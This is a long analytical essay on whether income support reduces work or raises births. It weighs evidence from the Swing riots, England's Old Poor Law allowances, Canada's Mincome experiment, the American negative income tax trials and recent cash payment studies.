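In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, and the unrest spread across much of England. It became known as the Swing riots, after the mythical "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on some of the threatening letters. Rioters burned barns and demanded money, and in six months they attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. A parish with a recorded threshing machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, compared with 13.6% for a parish without one.

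Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else may have produced both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect on riots. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Clay should have affected riots mainly by keeping machines out. Before 1830, parishes on heavy and light soils had similar amounts of unrest. In 1803 they also spent similar amounts per head on relief, so the parishes where machines later spread had not been unusually generous.

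The simple comparison gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots for each machine. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6, at least sixteen times as many. A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had about 0.21 fewer riots and 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil. The soil method divides the first difference by the second, which gives about 6.5.

The larger figure is hard to believe, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated because the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever had one advertised. If the records missed the same proportion everywhere, the true difference in machines was about nine times larger, and each machine accounts for roughly 0.7 riots. This rough correction still leaves an effect about twice the size of the simple estimate. The evidence that machines helped cause the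 riots is strong, but the estimated number of riots per machine is unreliable.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth suggest that men near these towns could leave for other work. They offer this only as suggestive evidence, because they had to use the simple method to compare the two groups.

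Relief may have discouraged workers from leaving. Block and Somers, following Boyer, explain that farmers worried about losing men they would need at harvest, and that winter relief gave those men a reason to stay. Relief also made the machines cheaper to use. If a farmer who paid a quarter of the parish's poor rate laid off a thresher at 8s. a week, and the parish gave the man 5s., the farmer saved 8s. in wages and paid 1s. 3d. more in tax, while his neighbours paid the other 3s. 9d. Relief given because machines had displaced workers could therefore encourage farmers to displace more. This follows from how parishes raised the money, but Caprettini and Voth did not test it, and it is unclear how many farmers made the calculation.

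### Enclosure, falling prices and the move north

Rural families lost income to enclosure as well as to machines. Enclosure turned common land into private holdings, so labourers lost the land where they had kept a cow or a few sheep, and many also lost the use of a vegetable garden. Reformers debated giving families small plots as an alternative to relief, but only a few places did it. Caprettini and Voth found a markedly stronger link between threshing machines and riots where landowners had enclosed more of the land, but their enclosure figures cover whole districts and can't show which villages had lost their commons.

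Prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, and the return to gold made the fall worse. Wages fell by less than the price of wheat, so a farmer had to sell more grain to pay the same man, and some farms failed. These losses were worst in wheat-growing parishes, which were also the ones that bought threshing machines. Wheat-growing parishes therefore had another reason to riot, but this does not seem to undermine the soil method, because prices were already low in the 1820s and light-soil parishes had no more unrest than others until 1830.

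The woollen trade was also moving from the Eastern Counties to the West Riding of Yorkshire, and war cut off wool from Germany and Spain. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham reports that spinners in the districts losing the trade earned 4d. a day, down from 7d. or 8d. forty years before. He thought scarce wool had made hand spinning unprofitable sooner than machines alone would have. Schneider's national total therefore probably includes some women whose work had moved elsewhere or disappeared before any machine replaced it.

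None of these causes began with a parish allowance, and each took away income that relief then partly replaced. Family budgets that Block and Somers cite show relief growing from a negligible share of income in low-wage farming areas around 1790 to 8% in 1821–40. These averages hide wide variation. In one Kent parish in the 1830s, 60% of farm labourers and small farmers needed relief in winter.

So Blaug's order of events fits the years after 1813 well, but it fits the 1795 crisis over high bread prices less well. It also does not rule out that relief prolonged the trouble by keeping people in places that no longer had enough work.

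### Whether relief kept the peace

*What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) provides the main evidence that relief reduced unrest. It compares relief per head in 39 English counties at six dates from 1685 to 1815 with the number of food riots that followed each date. Counties with relief one standard deviation above average had about half as many riots. But the result is not statistically significant after allowing for changes that affected every county at the same time, unless the last period is left out, and even then it is only weakly significant.

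In that last period, 1816 to 1830, the relationship reverses, and counties that gave more relief had more riots. Greif and Iyigun follow Malthus in interpreting this as a sign that relief had begun to increase the population. A simpler explanation is that parishes by then spent most where unemployment was worst, and people there had the most reason to riot. Comparing 39 counties over one period can't show which explanation is right. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns riots over food. Among 101 major riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, Greif and Iyigun class 21 as food riots and only 13 as resistance to new technology.

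There is little evidence about displaced workers in particular. High relief did not prevent the Swing riots, which were concentrated in the south and east. Sussex and Berkshire both spent well above the national average on relief and were among the worst-affected counties, though the riots might have been worse with less relief. Samantha Shave describes how Acts of 1818 and 1819 let parishes set up smaller committees and hire paid overseers to tighten relief. It would help to know whether parishes that used these powers had more riots in 1830. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to control for anger at the Poor Laws.

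Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that the Swing riots began for economic reasons and that their spread from parish to parish more than tripled the effect of local conditions. The rioters demanded higher wages, more work, and that parishes stop mixing relief with wages. Some assaulted poor law officials.

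## Whether parish relief made labourers idle or families larger

The case against parish relief is older than the Speenhamland scale. In 1786 Joseph Townsend, a clergyman, described goats and dogs on a Pacific island whose numbers settled at whatever the food supply would support. Townsend thought the numbers of the English poor would settle the same way if parishes stopped feeding them. He wrote that it was "only hunger which can spur and goad them" to work, and that the law guaranteed they would never go hungry.

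Block and Somers consider Malthus's 1798 argument identical to Townsend's. Malthus thought relief encouraged labourers to marry earlier. He expected their children to grow up and compete for the same jobs, which would lower wages for everyone, including labourers who never asked for relief.

Boyer's *Malthus Was Right After All* (1989) quotes the argument the Royal Commission adopted in 1834, that parish relief encouraged labourers to marry and have children. By this account, an unmarried labourer's income was barely enough to live on, but "he has only to marry, and it increases". It rose again with every child, until "the parish becomes his principal paymaster".

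### A father of three at Stradbroke

Economic theory supports the commissioners' view for some families. A father of three at Stradbroke, for example, earned 8s. a week and was guaranteed 12s. 3d. His family gained nothing unless he raised his earnings by more than half, and the guarantee stayed the same if the farmer dismissed him for slacking. In 81 of Clark and Page's 261 rural parishes, the guarantee at least matched the ordinary wage, so fathers of three there could also lose a penny of relief for each extra penny they earned.

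Clark and Page also mention an allegation that parish officers pressed farmers to hire married men before single ones, and to give them any extra work, because a family without a wage cost the parish more. This would strengthen the argument about marriage, since marrying would have improved a man's chances of a job as well as entitling him to an allowance. At Wellesbourne Mountford in Warwickshire, magistrates ordered 2s. a week for each member of a family, and the overseer complained that "consequently character is not considered".

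Most labourers did not face these terms. In the other 180 parishes, a father of three earned more than the guarantee. A single man's guarantee was much lower. The Berkshire scale allowed him 3s. when the loaf cost 1s., less than half an ordinary farm wage. The argument that relief made men idle is therefore strongest for fathers of several young children in low-wage parishes, and the argument that it encouraged marriage depends on whether young men considered the relief they would later receive as fathers.

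### Births and marriages

By 1832 about 80% of parishes in the south-east paid child allowances, down from more than 90% in 1824. Most started with the third or fourth child. The usual rate was 1s. 6d. a week for that child and each later one, which was about 14% of a labourer's yearly earnings and roughly what parish scales assumed a child cost to keep. Parishes paid only while enough of the children were under 10 or 12. If births were two and a half years apart and the parish paid families with three children under 10, a third child brought in an allowance for five years, which Boyer values at 63% of a year's earnings. Where payments began with the fourth child, that child brought in an allowance for only two and a half years, worth 34% of a year's earnings.

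If Malthus was right, births should have been highest where allowances began earliest. Boyer tested this in 214 parishes across twelve south-eastern counties by comparing births per 100 families in 1826–30 with the date each parish reported in 1832 for the start of its allowances. He controlled for labourers' income, population density, housing, infant deaths, allotments of land and cottage industry.

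| Allowance began with | Value of the first allowance, as a share of a year's earnings | Extra births, simpler estimate | Extra births, preferred estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third child | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| Fourth child | 34% | 11% | 17% |
| Fifth child or later | 0% | 9% | 17% |

The extra births are relative to parishes that paid no child allowance. The simpler estimates use infant deaths per birth to help explain the birth rate, so an error in counting births distorts both sides of the equation. Boyer prefers a method that avoids this problem.

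The bottom row is hard to explain. With births two and a half years apart, a family never had five children under 10, so the allowance was worth nothing if it stopped at age 10 and about 27% of a year's earnings if it continued to age 12. Yet the preferred estimate is as high as for parishes that began at four. Boyer suggests that parishes that started with a later child may have paid until the children were older, or that mothers may have stopped breastfeeding sooner and had children closer together, but there are no data on either. Parishes with allowances may also have differed from the others in some way that Boyer's data missed and that would have led to more births anyway.

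Boyer tested whether high birth rates had led parishes to adopt allowances, and found no sign of it. But the test relies mainly on the share of men in farming to predict which parishes paid allowances. That is valid only if farming affected births in no other way, and Boyer acknowledges that other studies have often found a link between farming and birth rates. The parishes also described their policies in 1832, after the births in question, and some had probably stopped paying allowances by then.

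Boyer also estimates that allowances raised England's birth rate by 14.2% in 1824, and that without them it would have fallen between about 1780 and 1820 instead of rising. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the rest of the country responded as the south-east did.

Huzel's *The Demographic Impact of the Old Poor Law* (1980) had used the same census returns and reached the opposite conclusion, that Malthus's proposition should "be turned on its head". Boyer describes Huzel's three comparisons. In the first, births and marriages rose and infant deaths fell in most of 22 parishes after they abolished allowances. The other two used parishes in Kent. One compared 11 that both topped up wages and paid child allowances with 18 that did neither, and the other compared 49 by their rules on child allowances. Neither Kent comparison showed that allowances raised births or marriages, and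 if anything both rates were lower in parishes that paid them.

Boyer objects that Huzel's comparisons leave out income. Parishes with low wages tended to pay more generous allowances, and couples with less money had fewer children. A parish might also have dropped its allowances because wages had risen, and higher wages would also have led more couples to marry. This is a serious problem for Huzel's results, though Boyer's own controls may also have been incomplete.

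Greif and Iyigun side with Boyer, but their results are mixed. Across 39 counties, more relief was associated with slower population growth until the 1780s or the 1820s, depending on the method, and with faster growth afterwards. They suggest that in the earlier period, people who could rely on the parish in old age had less need for children to support them. However, population growth is a poor measure of births because it also depends on how many people move away.

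Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, tested the claim about marriage more directly. They used the 1851 census, which recorded marital status by age, unlike the first four censuses. They compared counties that had many farm labourers and widespread Speenhamland-style relief with other counties, and concluded that Malthus was mistaken. They also cite a study of Suffolk in which the areas with the highest relief per head had the slowest population growth between 1780 and 1834. Those areas had lost their industry, so people had reason to leave.

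Women in their early twenties in 1851 had been small children when the Old Poor Law ended, so their marriages are evidence about Malthus's argument only if counties kept their marriage habits for a generation after the allowances stopped. The 1851 comparison also uses whole counties, although relief differed from parish to parish.

Wrigley and Smith's findings still conflict with Boyer's. Boyer can't tell whether couples in allowance parishes married earlier or had more children once married, but cites research showing that fertility within marriage hardly changed between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. If so, most of the extra births must have come from more marriages or earlier ones, and Wrigley and Smith find no sign of either.

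Relief could also enlarge families by keeping children alive. *The new poor law and the health of the population* estimates that the cuts after 1834 raised deaths at ages one to four by 8–10%.

Even Malthus conceded in 1807 that relief had not raised births as much as one might expect, and he attributed this to "the difficulty of procuring habitations". Boyer's data fit this explanation, since a parish with 10% more families per house had about 3% fewer births. Some effect of allowances on births seems plausible, but the bottom row of the table suggests that Boyer's estimates of that effect are too high.

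### Who was out of work, and when

According to Clark and Page, Blaug objected that relief was too small to change anyone's behaviour and went mostly to the old and infirm. Samantha Williams's research fits this, since payments in the two Bedfordshire communities she studied nearly always went to elderly people and single mothers, according to the University of Cambridge. But across the south and east as a whole, Boyer reports that men rose from about a third of the people on relief in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820, and that the share of recipients who were of working age also rose.

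A small payment can also carry a strong disincentive. The father of four at Todenham who earned 9s. and received 1s. gained nothing by earning another shilling, because his relief fell by the same amount, as it did for a man at Stradbroke. But he needed only one more shilling in earnings to get beyond the taper, while the man at Stradbroke needed more than four. Neither man would have lost any income by losing his job if the overseer paid the full guarantee.

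Block and Somers doubt that overseers gave relief to men who shirked. Most rural parishes were so small that officials knew which farms had vacancies and which had laid men off, and they readily refused anyone they suspected of shirking. But a small parish could also make refusal harder. Blaug noted in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* that the Royal Commission had some evidence of higher relief per head in small parishes, supposedly because magistrates and farm workers knew each other personally, though he did not test this.

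The timing of relief is better evidence. After 1813 spending peaked in winter, when farms had little work, and a man who took relief in January and a job in April was not choosing idleness. Boyer adds that fewer able-bodied men received casual relief in livestock districts, where farms needed about the same number of workers all year, even though the men there had the same legal right to it. Seasonal farm work can't explain all relief spending, because Clark and Page found that even the most urban parishes in the South East spent £0.78 a head, compared with £0.25 in the North.

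If relief encouraged farmers in grain districts to lay men off for the winter, it reduced employment by lowering demand for labor. To a visitor, the laid-off men would have looked much like men refusing to work.

The fall in spending after each bread crisis is weaker evidence. Where parishes used a scale, cheaper bread automatically reduced the payment, which explains part of the fall. The fall does show that families did not stay on relief at the old level once they could afford bread, but it does not show how hard they worked while receiving it.

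### Complaints about roundsmen

Many of the most vivid complaints about lazy labourers concerned men the parish had placed in make-work jobs. A Mr. Hennant of Thorney Abbey, in Cambridgeshire, complained about the work of men allotted to him under the labour rate. They answered that if he discharged them, "you must keep us, or have others of the same sort". Stephen Cadby of Westbury, in Wiltshire, thought the worst result was a "spirit of laziness and insubordination" among men who knew they would get their money whatever they did.

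Block and Somers accept that there may be truth in this, and trace the problem to the jobs. A farmer could dismiss a regular labourer who worked badly, or keep a good one on through the winter. Neither prospect meant much to a man sent by the parish, because he would get relief anyway and the job offered no prospects. This was a real drawback of the roundsman system and the labour rate.

The Royal Commission feared that the roundsmen's bad habits would spread to men with regular jobs. Block and Somers think it more likely that seeing the roundsmen made those men afraid of losing their jobs. Neither side had much direct evidence.

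### What farm output can rule out

If relief had ruined the work habits of farm labourers in general, farms should have produced less per worker. Block and Somers collect the available estimates. Land under wheat in England grew by almost 39% between 1801 and 1836. One historian puts the rise in yield per acre at 33% between 1790 and 1830, and another at 15% between 1801 and 1831. Together, these estimates imply that wheat output rose by between 60% and 85%. The number of men working in agriculture rose by only about 8% between 1811 and 1831.

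Those figures overstate the gain per worker. Some of the new wheat land had presumably grown other crops, and threshing machines would have raised output per worker even if the workers slowed down. Gregory Clark, the most sceptical about farm progress in these decades, thinks output per worker was flat or rose slightly. Even his estimate is incompatible with a general collapse of work on the land. Clark and Page later compared parishes before and after the 1834 cuts and also found no sign of the losses that the commissioners had described.

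A smaller effect is much harder to exclude. Suppose that one labourer in three had at least three young children, and that the 261 parishes were typical. About one labourer in ten would then have faced the full taper on his ordinary wage. If each of those men had worked 10% less, total farm work would have fallen by 1%; if they had halved their effort, by 5%. Neither the overseers' accounts nor the census recorded hours, and historians' estimates of the rise in wheat yields differ by 18 percentage points, so a loss of either size could not be detected in national figures.

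## Work under Mincome and the American negative income tax experiments

Researchers ran the North American experiments of the 1960s and 1970s largely to measure how many hours people worked while they received payments, which the English records left out. Every few months, they asked families on a negative income tax and a comparison group the same questions about their jobs. For decades, most reviews concluded that people had worked a little less. Recent work suggests that married couples cut back more than those reviews reported, and that some single mothers worked more.

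### Mincome's design

Canada's federal government and the province of Manitoba jointly set up Mincome. In 1971 a Senate report had called the guaranteed income an idea "whose time has come", as Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons recount in *The Impact of an Experimental Guaranteed Income on Crime and Violence* (2020). Families enrolled between November 1974 and October 1975 and could receive payments for three years. They lived in Winnipeg, in scattered rural towns, or in the saturation site of Dauphin.

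In Winnipeg, researchers assigned families at random to a comparison group or to one of several plans. Riddell and Riddell's *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (2025) lists the plans for couples, which paired a yearly guarantee of C$3,800, C$4,800 or C$5,800 with a taper of 35%, 50% or 75%, in every combination except the highest guarantee with the lowest taper. Payments stopped once a family earned about C$5,070 under the least generous plan, and about C$13,700 under the plan that reached furthest up the income scale. Mincome's technical report, quoted in *Evaluating the basic income using an experiment* (2019), called the guarantee and the taper "crucial for policy purposes" because they would largely determine how much people worked and what the program cost.

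To save money, the researchers rarely put the poorest families on the most generous plans. Assignment was therefore random only among families with similar incomes, so a fair analysis has to compare families within the same income group. Riddell and Riddell note that early studies of the experiments did not always do this properly.

Dauphin had a single plan, which gave a family of four with no earnings the equivalent of C$19,500 a year in 2014 prices, about half the town's median household income. Payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so they stopped once earnings reached C$39,000. Staff went door to door to explain the program, and residents applied by mail and could join after it had started. At least 706 households, with 2,128 people, received payments at some point, or 18% to 20% of the population of the town and the surrounding countryside. Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis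 of 'The Town with No Poverty'*, cites an estimate that about a third of Dauphin's families qualified, which suggests that many eligible families never claimed.

Mincome's guarantees rose with inflation, but its budget did not. According to *When Poverty Disappears* (Calnitsky, 2016), the governments kept paying the families and cut the research. Mincome closed without a final report, and most of what Dauphin's residents had told interviewers stayed on paper in an archive. In 1981 the federal government paid to save some of the data. By 1983 researchers had digitized part of the Winnipeg records, but few people were still interested in the policy.

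### Hours in Winnipeg

For more than thirty years, the standard figures on work under Mincome came from the economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson, who used the Winnipeg records. In studies published in 1991 and 1993, they found that the payments reduced men's work by 17 hours a year, or 1%, and wives' work by 15 hours, or 3%. Unmarried women worked 4% or 5% less, depending on the account. Based on these results, one magazine article quoted by Riddell and Riddell called the experiment "a staggering success".

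Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce Hum and Simpson's results. The digitized file contains 701 Winnipeg couples, of whom 325 were on a payment plan, 181 were in the comparison group, and 195 never took part. Hum and Simpson reported 302 couples on a plan and 348 in the comparison group, even though the experiment deliberately had fewer comparison families. Riddell and Riddell also found that the file records zero hours of work for the 195 absent couples, when it should mark their hours as missing. They suspect that Hum and Simpson counted these couples as comparison families who did no work. This would have lowered the comparison group's average hours and hidden a fall in hours among the families who got payments.

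The sample sizes fit this explanation, but the results fit it less well. Husbands in the comparison group in Riddell and Riddell's data worked about 1,480 hours a year. Adding about 170 men with zero hours would have roughly halved that average, and a simple comparison would then have shown men on payments working hundreds of hours more than the others. Hum and Simpson found almost no difference, so something else must have offset the mistake, or they made a different one. Nobody can check, because neither their data nor their code survives in usable form. Their figure for men also included single men without children, who might respond differently from fathers.

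Riddell and Riddell made new estimates from the paper files, so their results do not depend on knowing what went wrong in the old ones. They added couples who had separated and a later batch of families whose records had never been digitized, which raised the sample from 506 couples to 821. They estimate that Mincome reduced wives' work by 144 hours a year, or 26%, and husbands' by 123 hours, or 8%. The share of wives with a job fell by 7 percentage points and the share of husbands by almost 5.

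The result for wives barely changes when only the old digitized file is used, which gives a fall of 145 hours. The result for husbands is weaker, because the old file gives a fall of 90 hours that is not statistically significant, and the 95% range around the new estimate runs from about 10 to 235 hours. The evidence that wives in Winnipeg worked substantially less is fairly strong. Husbands probably worked less too, but it is unclear by how much.

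### The fall in Dauphin

Calnitsky and Latner studied Dauphin using the wages households reported to the office that calculated their payments. They counted a household as participating in the labor market in any month when it had wages. They compared the change in Dauphin with the change among households elsewhere in Manitoba, a method called difference-in-differences. This method removes any fixed gap between the groups and gives the right answer if they would otherwise have followed the same trend.

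| Group | Households | Share with wages, two years before | Share with wages, during Mincome | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin | 147 | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 |
| Scattered, with payments | 45 | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 |
| Scattered, without payments | 100 | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 |

Labor market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than among households without payments. The scattered households that received payments had the same guarantee and taper as Dauphin but lived among people outside the program. Their participation fell by 8.2 points more than that of households without payments. Calnitsky and Latner treat this as the effect on individuals and attribute the other 3.1 points to the community.

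The split between individual and community effects is uncertain. Only 45 scattered households received payments, so the 95% range for the community effect runs from about −1 to 7 points. That range is probably too narrow, because the published standard errors match a calculation that treats every month of every household as a separate observation, even though a household with no wages in March will often have none in April. For the same reason, the uncertainty about the 11.3 points is larger than the published standard errors indicate.

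An 11-point fall seems impossible to reconcile with Hum and Simpson's 1% and 3%. Community effects can't explain much of the gap, because participation also fell sharply among the scattered households. The measures also differ, since Hum and Simpson counted hours and Calnitsky and Latner counted households with no wages. But the larger reason is probably that Hum and Simpson's figures are wrong. Among couples in Dauphin, the fall was 7.4 points, fairly close to the falls in employment that Riddell and Riddell found for wives and husbands in Winnipeg.

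Three problems would exaggerate the fall measured in Dauphin, so its exact size is still in doubt. Families there chose to sign up, and those that expected to lose wages had the most reason to do so. The Dauphin sample was also older, with about 39% over 50, compared with 13% of the unpaid group. More of its members were therefore close to retirement, and difference-in-differences does not correct for people retiring during the study. Finally, households on payments received more money if they underreported their wages, while unpaid households gained nothing by doing so.

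Age can't fully explain the decline, because the largest drop, 18.6 points, was among young households. Census figures also suggest a real effect for men. Men's age-adjusted labor force participation in Dauphin was about the same as elsewhere in rural Manitoba in 1971 and 1981, but lower in 1976, midway through the experiment. There was no such gap for women.

The 11.3-point drop in labor market participation applies only to people who took payments. If a fifth of residents took them and the others worked as much as before, participation in the town as a whole fell by about 2 points. A national program could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how many people claimed payments.

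### What people did instead

In August 1976 Mincome asked participants in Dauphin why they had joined, and 322 wrote answers. Only 35 gave a reason that suggested they were working less. Of these, twelve could not find work, eight were ill, disabled or old, eight wanted to look after family, and seven wanted to study. A 31-year-old woman wanted to "spend a year at home with my children" and had two years of university left. Calnitsky and Latner stress that nobody described quitting for a life of leisure. But the question was about joining the program, and people may have been reluctant to tell the office paying them that they did not feel like working.

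*Life after Work* (Calnitsky, Latner and Forget, 2019) used a different survey, from the randomized part of Mincome, to examine the reasons people gave for being out of work. The payments led more people, especially women, to say they were caring for someone or studying, and somewhat more to say they were self-employed. Fewer people gave health as the reason. The number who said they did not want to work also grew relatively strongly, with the strongest growth among people who were unhappy with the job or its conditions.

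Some people did use the money to avoid work, and many of them seem to have been avoiding particular jobs. This should make employers offer more, and Calnitsky's dissertation reports higher wage offers in Dauphin.

Wives in Winnipeg seem to have benefited at home. About two years into the experiment, 57% of wives in the comparison group were satisfied with their husband's help around the house, and Riddell and Riddell estimate that the payments raised this share by 15 points. Satisfaction with the marriage was 12 points higher among wives on payments. At enrollment, 69% of comparison wives had been satisfied with their husband's help and 87% happy with the marriage. Most of the later gap therefore came from a decline in the comparison group, while wives on payments stayed close to the levels at enrollment. The payments may have protected couples from strain in a period of high inflation. The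 women who answered the later survey may also have differed from those who answered the first one.

### Hospital visits and schooling

Mincome's most quoted result outside the labor market concerns health. Forget (2011), in *The Town with No Poverty*, used records from Manitoba's public health insurance system and matched each Dauphin resident with three similar people from elsewhere in the province. Hospital stays in Dauphin fell 8.5% relative to the matched group, particularly for accidents, injuries and mental health. Forget suggested that savings on hospitals might cover part of the cost of a guaranteed income.

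Dauphin's residents went to hospital more often than the matched group in the early 1970s, but the gap was already shrinking before Mincome began. Green calculates that at the same pace it would have closed by about 1979 or 1980 without any payments. It kept shrinking for years after the payments stopped, and two of the largest drops came in that period. Forget argued that the guarantee reduced stress even among people who never claimed, because they knew it was there, but that effect could not have continued once the guarantee ended.

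After adjusting for the long-term trend, Green estimated that hospital use in Dauphin was about 5% higher during Mincome. That could be good news if the payments let people afford time off for treatment they had postponed. But the estimate uses one town and only a few years of data before the payments, and it assumes that the trend would have continued in a straight line. In the published version, Green (2022) is more cautious and says that the short periods before and during the experiment raise serious doubts about the data's usefulness. The safest conclusion is that Mincome provides no evidence of lower hospital costs. Forget also found no effect on babies' birth weight, which depends less than hospital use on when people choose to seek care.

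The schooling result matches the timing of the payments more closely. Forget (2012), a policy brief also titled *The Town with No Poverty*, reports that during Mincome, Dauphin's grade 11 students were much more likely to continue to grade 12 than students in Winnipeg or in other rural areas. Before and after the experiment, they were less likely to continue or only insignificantly more likely. This pattern would be expected if the payments kept students in school. But a town of 9,000 has few students in each grade, so a few students' decisions could change the rate a lot. If the effect is real, young people spent some of the time they weren't working in school.

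### The American experiments

The United States ran its first experiment in three urban areas of New Jersey and in Scranton, Pennsylvania, from 1968. Others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. New Jersey's guarantees ranged from half the official poverty line to 125% of it, and payments fell by 30 to 70 cents for each dollar earned. The guarantees in Seattle and Denver were more generous. Most families got payments for three years, and some in Seattle and Denver for five.

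Men who received payments in the experiments worked 0.5% to 9% less than men in the comparison groups, according to the reviews that Calnitsky and Latner cite. Another review put the reductions at 0–27% for wives and 15–30% for single mothers. Riddell and Riddell's estimates for married couples are mostly larger. The older American figures in the table come from a 1987 survey by the economist Gary Burtless, and the older Winnipeg figures come from Hum and Simpson.

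| Experiment | Husbands' hours, older estimate | Husbands' hours, Riddell and Riddell | Wives' hours, older estimate | Wives' hours, Riddell and Riddell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | −1% | −2% | −25% | −36% |
| Gary | −6.5% | none | +5% | none |
| Seattle and Denver | −7% | −10% (Denver only) | −14% | −21% (Denver only) |
| Winnipeg | −1% | −8% | −3% | −26% |

The original New Jersey analysis used only 693 of the 1,357 families. It left out couples who separated, people who missed too many interviews, and data from the first and last six months. With so few observations, even a 25% fall in wives' hours was not statistically significant, and reviewers took this to mean there was no effect. Riddell and Riddell restored the missing families. Across the New Jersey experiment, husbands still hardly changed their hours, although those in Scranton cut theirs by about 9%.

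In January 1969, a few months after the New Jersey experiment enrolled its first families, the state opened a generous welfare program to families with an unemployed father. Comparison families could now get help too, and families offered the negative income tax had to choose each month between it and welfare. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding a guarantee where welfare already existed. An analysis published in 1977 concluded that the effects on work would have been similar without the new program.

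Riddell and Riddell leave out Gary and Seattle because their payment and comparison groups differed before payments began. In Seattle, the whole comparison group joined in December 1970, while half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971. In between, the collapse of orders at Boeing pushed local unemployment to 14%. Before the experiment, husbands in the payment group earned less than husbands in the comparison group, by about 40% of the sample's average earnings. Layoffs at steel mills caused a similar problem in Gary. Many participants also dropped out, and *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) reports that the Gary sample shrank from 1,799 families to 967.

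Single mothers are the main exception to the pattern of shorter hours. In an earlier paper, *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2021), Riddell and Riddell found that single mothers on Mincome were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a job than those in the comparison group, and worked about 210 more hours a year. In Denver, mothers who had been working before the experiment cut their hours by around 10%, but those who had been on welfare raised theirs by about 35%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so earlier studies that looked only at the average missed them.

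The taper explains this well. Manitoba's welfare system took away nearly a dollar for each dollar a mother earned beyond a small exempt amount, while Mincome took between 35 and 75 cents. A mother who moved from welfare to Mincome still had an income guarantee but kept more of what she earned, whereas a married man with a steady job and no welfare faced a taper he had not faced before. In Dauphin, single-headed households reduced their work more than couples did, but that group also included older people and people without children, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the result for single mothers.

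### Unreported earnings and temporary payments

Nearly all of these results depend on what families told interviewers. As in Dauphin, only families on payments gained by hiding earnings, and a 50% taper meant that every $100 they hid raised their payment by $50. If they reported a smaller share of their work than other families did, part of the measured fall in hours did not happen. In the early 1980s, economists studied this kind of misreporting in the Gary and Seattle–Denver experiments.

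Underreporting matters most for wives, because a small amount of hidden work would explain much of the estimated fall in their hours. In Denver that fall was 101 hours a year, or about two hours a week, which an unreported cleaning or babysitting job could easily account for. Riddell and Riddell's larger samples do not solve this problem, since they use the same interviews.

Participants also knew that the payments would end. Some may have taken time off while the payments replaced part of their lost earnings, planning to make up the income later, which would make the effect of a permanent program look too large. Others may have kept jobs they would have left if the payments had been permanent, since three years of payments is little reason to give up a career, and this would make the effect look too small. The Denver experiment promised a small group 20 years of payments, but the government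 later abandoned the 20-year plan.

*The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018), by David Price and Jae Song, suggests that temporary payments had lasting effects. Price and Song used Social Security records to trace participants in the Seattle and Denver experiments for four decades. Adults in families that received payments earned about $1,800 a year less after the experiment ended. Most of the gap occurred between the ages of 50 and 60, so they may have retired earlier. The study found no significant effects on their children's later lives.

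It is surprising that three to five years of payments would change people's earnings decades later, and Seattle's faulty assignment may explain some of the later gap. Price and Song found that among Seattle families with at least two children, the two groups worked different hours even before the payments began. I would not rely on the result unless Denver alone showed the same pattern.

### Why people read the results differently

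The same fall in hours can be a large or small percentage, depending on the average it is divided by. Burtless's survey put the drop for wives in Seattle and Denver at 101 hours a year, or 14%. Riddell and Riddell also estimate a drop of 101 hours for Denver alone, but they divide it by a lower average and get 21%. Both estimates amount to about two hours a week. Percentages for wives are large partly because few wives had jobs. In New Jersey only 15% did, so a fall of 86 hours a year was a 36% drop.

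The couple's combined total is more useful for a government budget. The new estimates imply that couples worked about 13% less in Winnipeg, 12% less in Denver and 6% less in New Jersey. These reductions are much larger than the 1.6% to 3.3% that Hoynes and Rothstein calculated for a UBI, but their figure covers only the income effect, and most families in the experiments also faced a taper of 50% or more.

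Reviewers also often treated statistically insignificant results as zero. A 2018 review quoted by Riddell and Riddell described the effect on employment as negative but "generally not statistically significant". This fairly described the published estimates, but small samples and discarded families were a large part of the reason they were not significant.

People also disagree about what counts as a loss. Calnitsky and Latner call the 11-point fall in Dauphin moderate, and compare it to the gap in labor force participation between Canada and Belgium before the 2008 financial crisis. They also think some of the reduction in work was worthwhile, because people spent the time on children or education. Someone worried about the cost could reply that each hour not worked reduces tax revenue and, under a taper, increases the payment, however the person spends the time.

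Green (2021), in *Labour Supply Issues Related to a Basic Income and Income Assistance*, finds that women responded much more to changes in wages and income at the time of the experiments than they do now, and that most recent estimates show only modest responses from both men and women. The large reductions in work among wives in the experiments are therefore a poor guide to what most women would do today. However, Riddell and Riddell cite Canadian research showing that married women who work few hours still respond more strongly than others, and their families are among the most likely to qualify for a guarantee.

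## Work under recent cash payments

In the 1970s experiments, payments shrank as families earned more. Most newer payments stay the same however much recipients earn, so the newer trials come closer to measuring the income effect alone.

| Place | Payment | Recipients and comparison group | Length | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 1,000 people on low incomes; 2,000 similar people got $50 | 3 years, 2020–23 | Employment down 4.1 points; 1.3 fewer hours a week |
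| Germany | €1,200 a month | 107 people living alone; 1,580 similar people got no payment | 3 years from 2021 | No clear change in employment; 1.3 fewer hours a week, not statistically significant |
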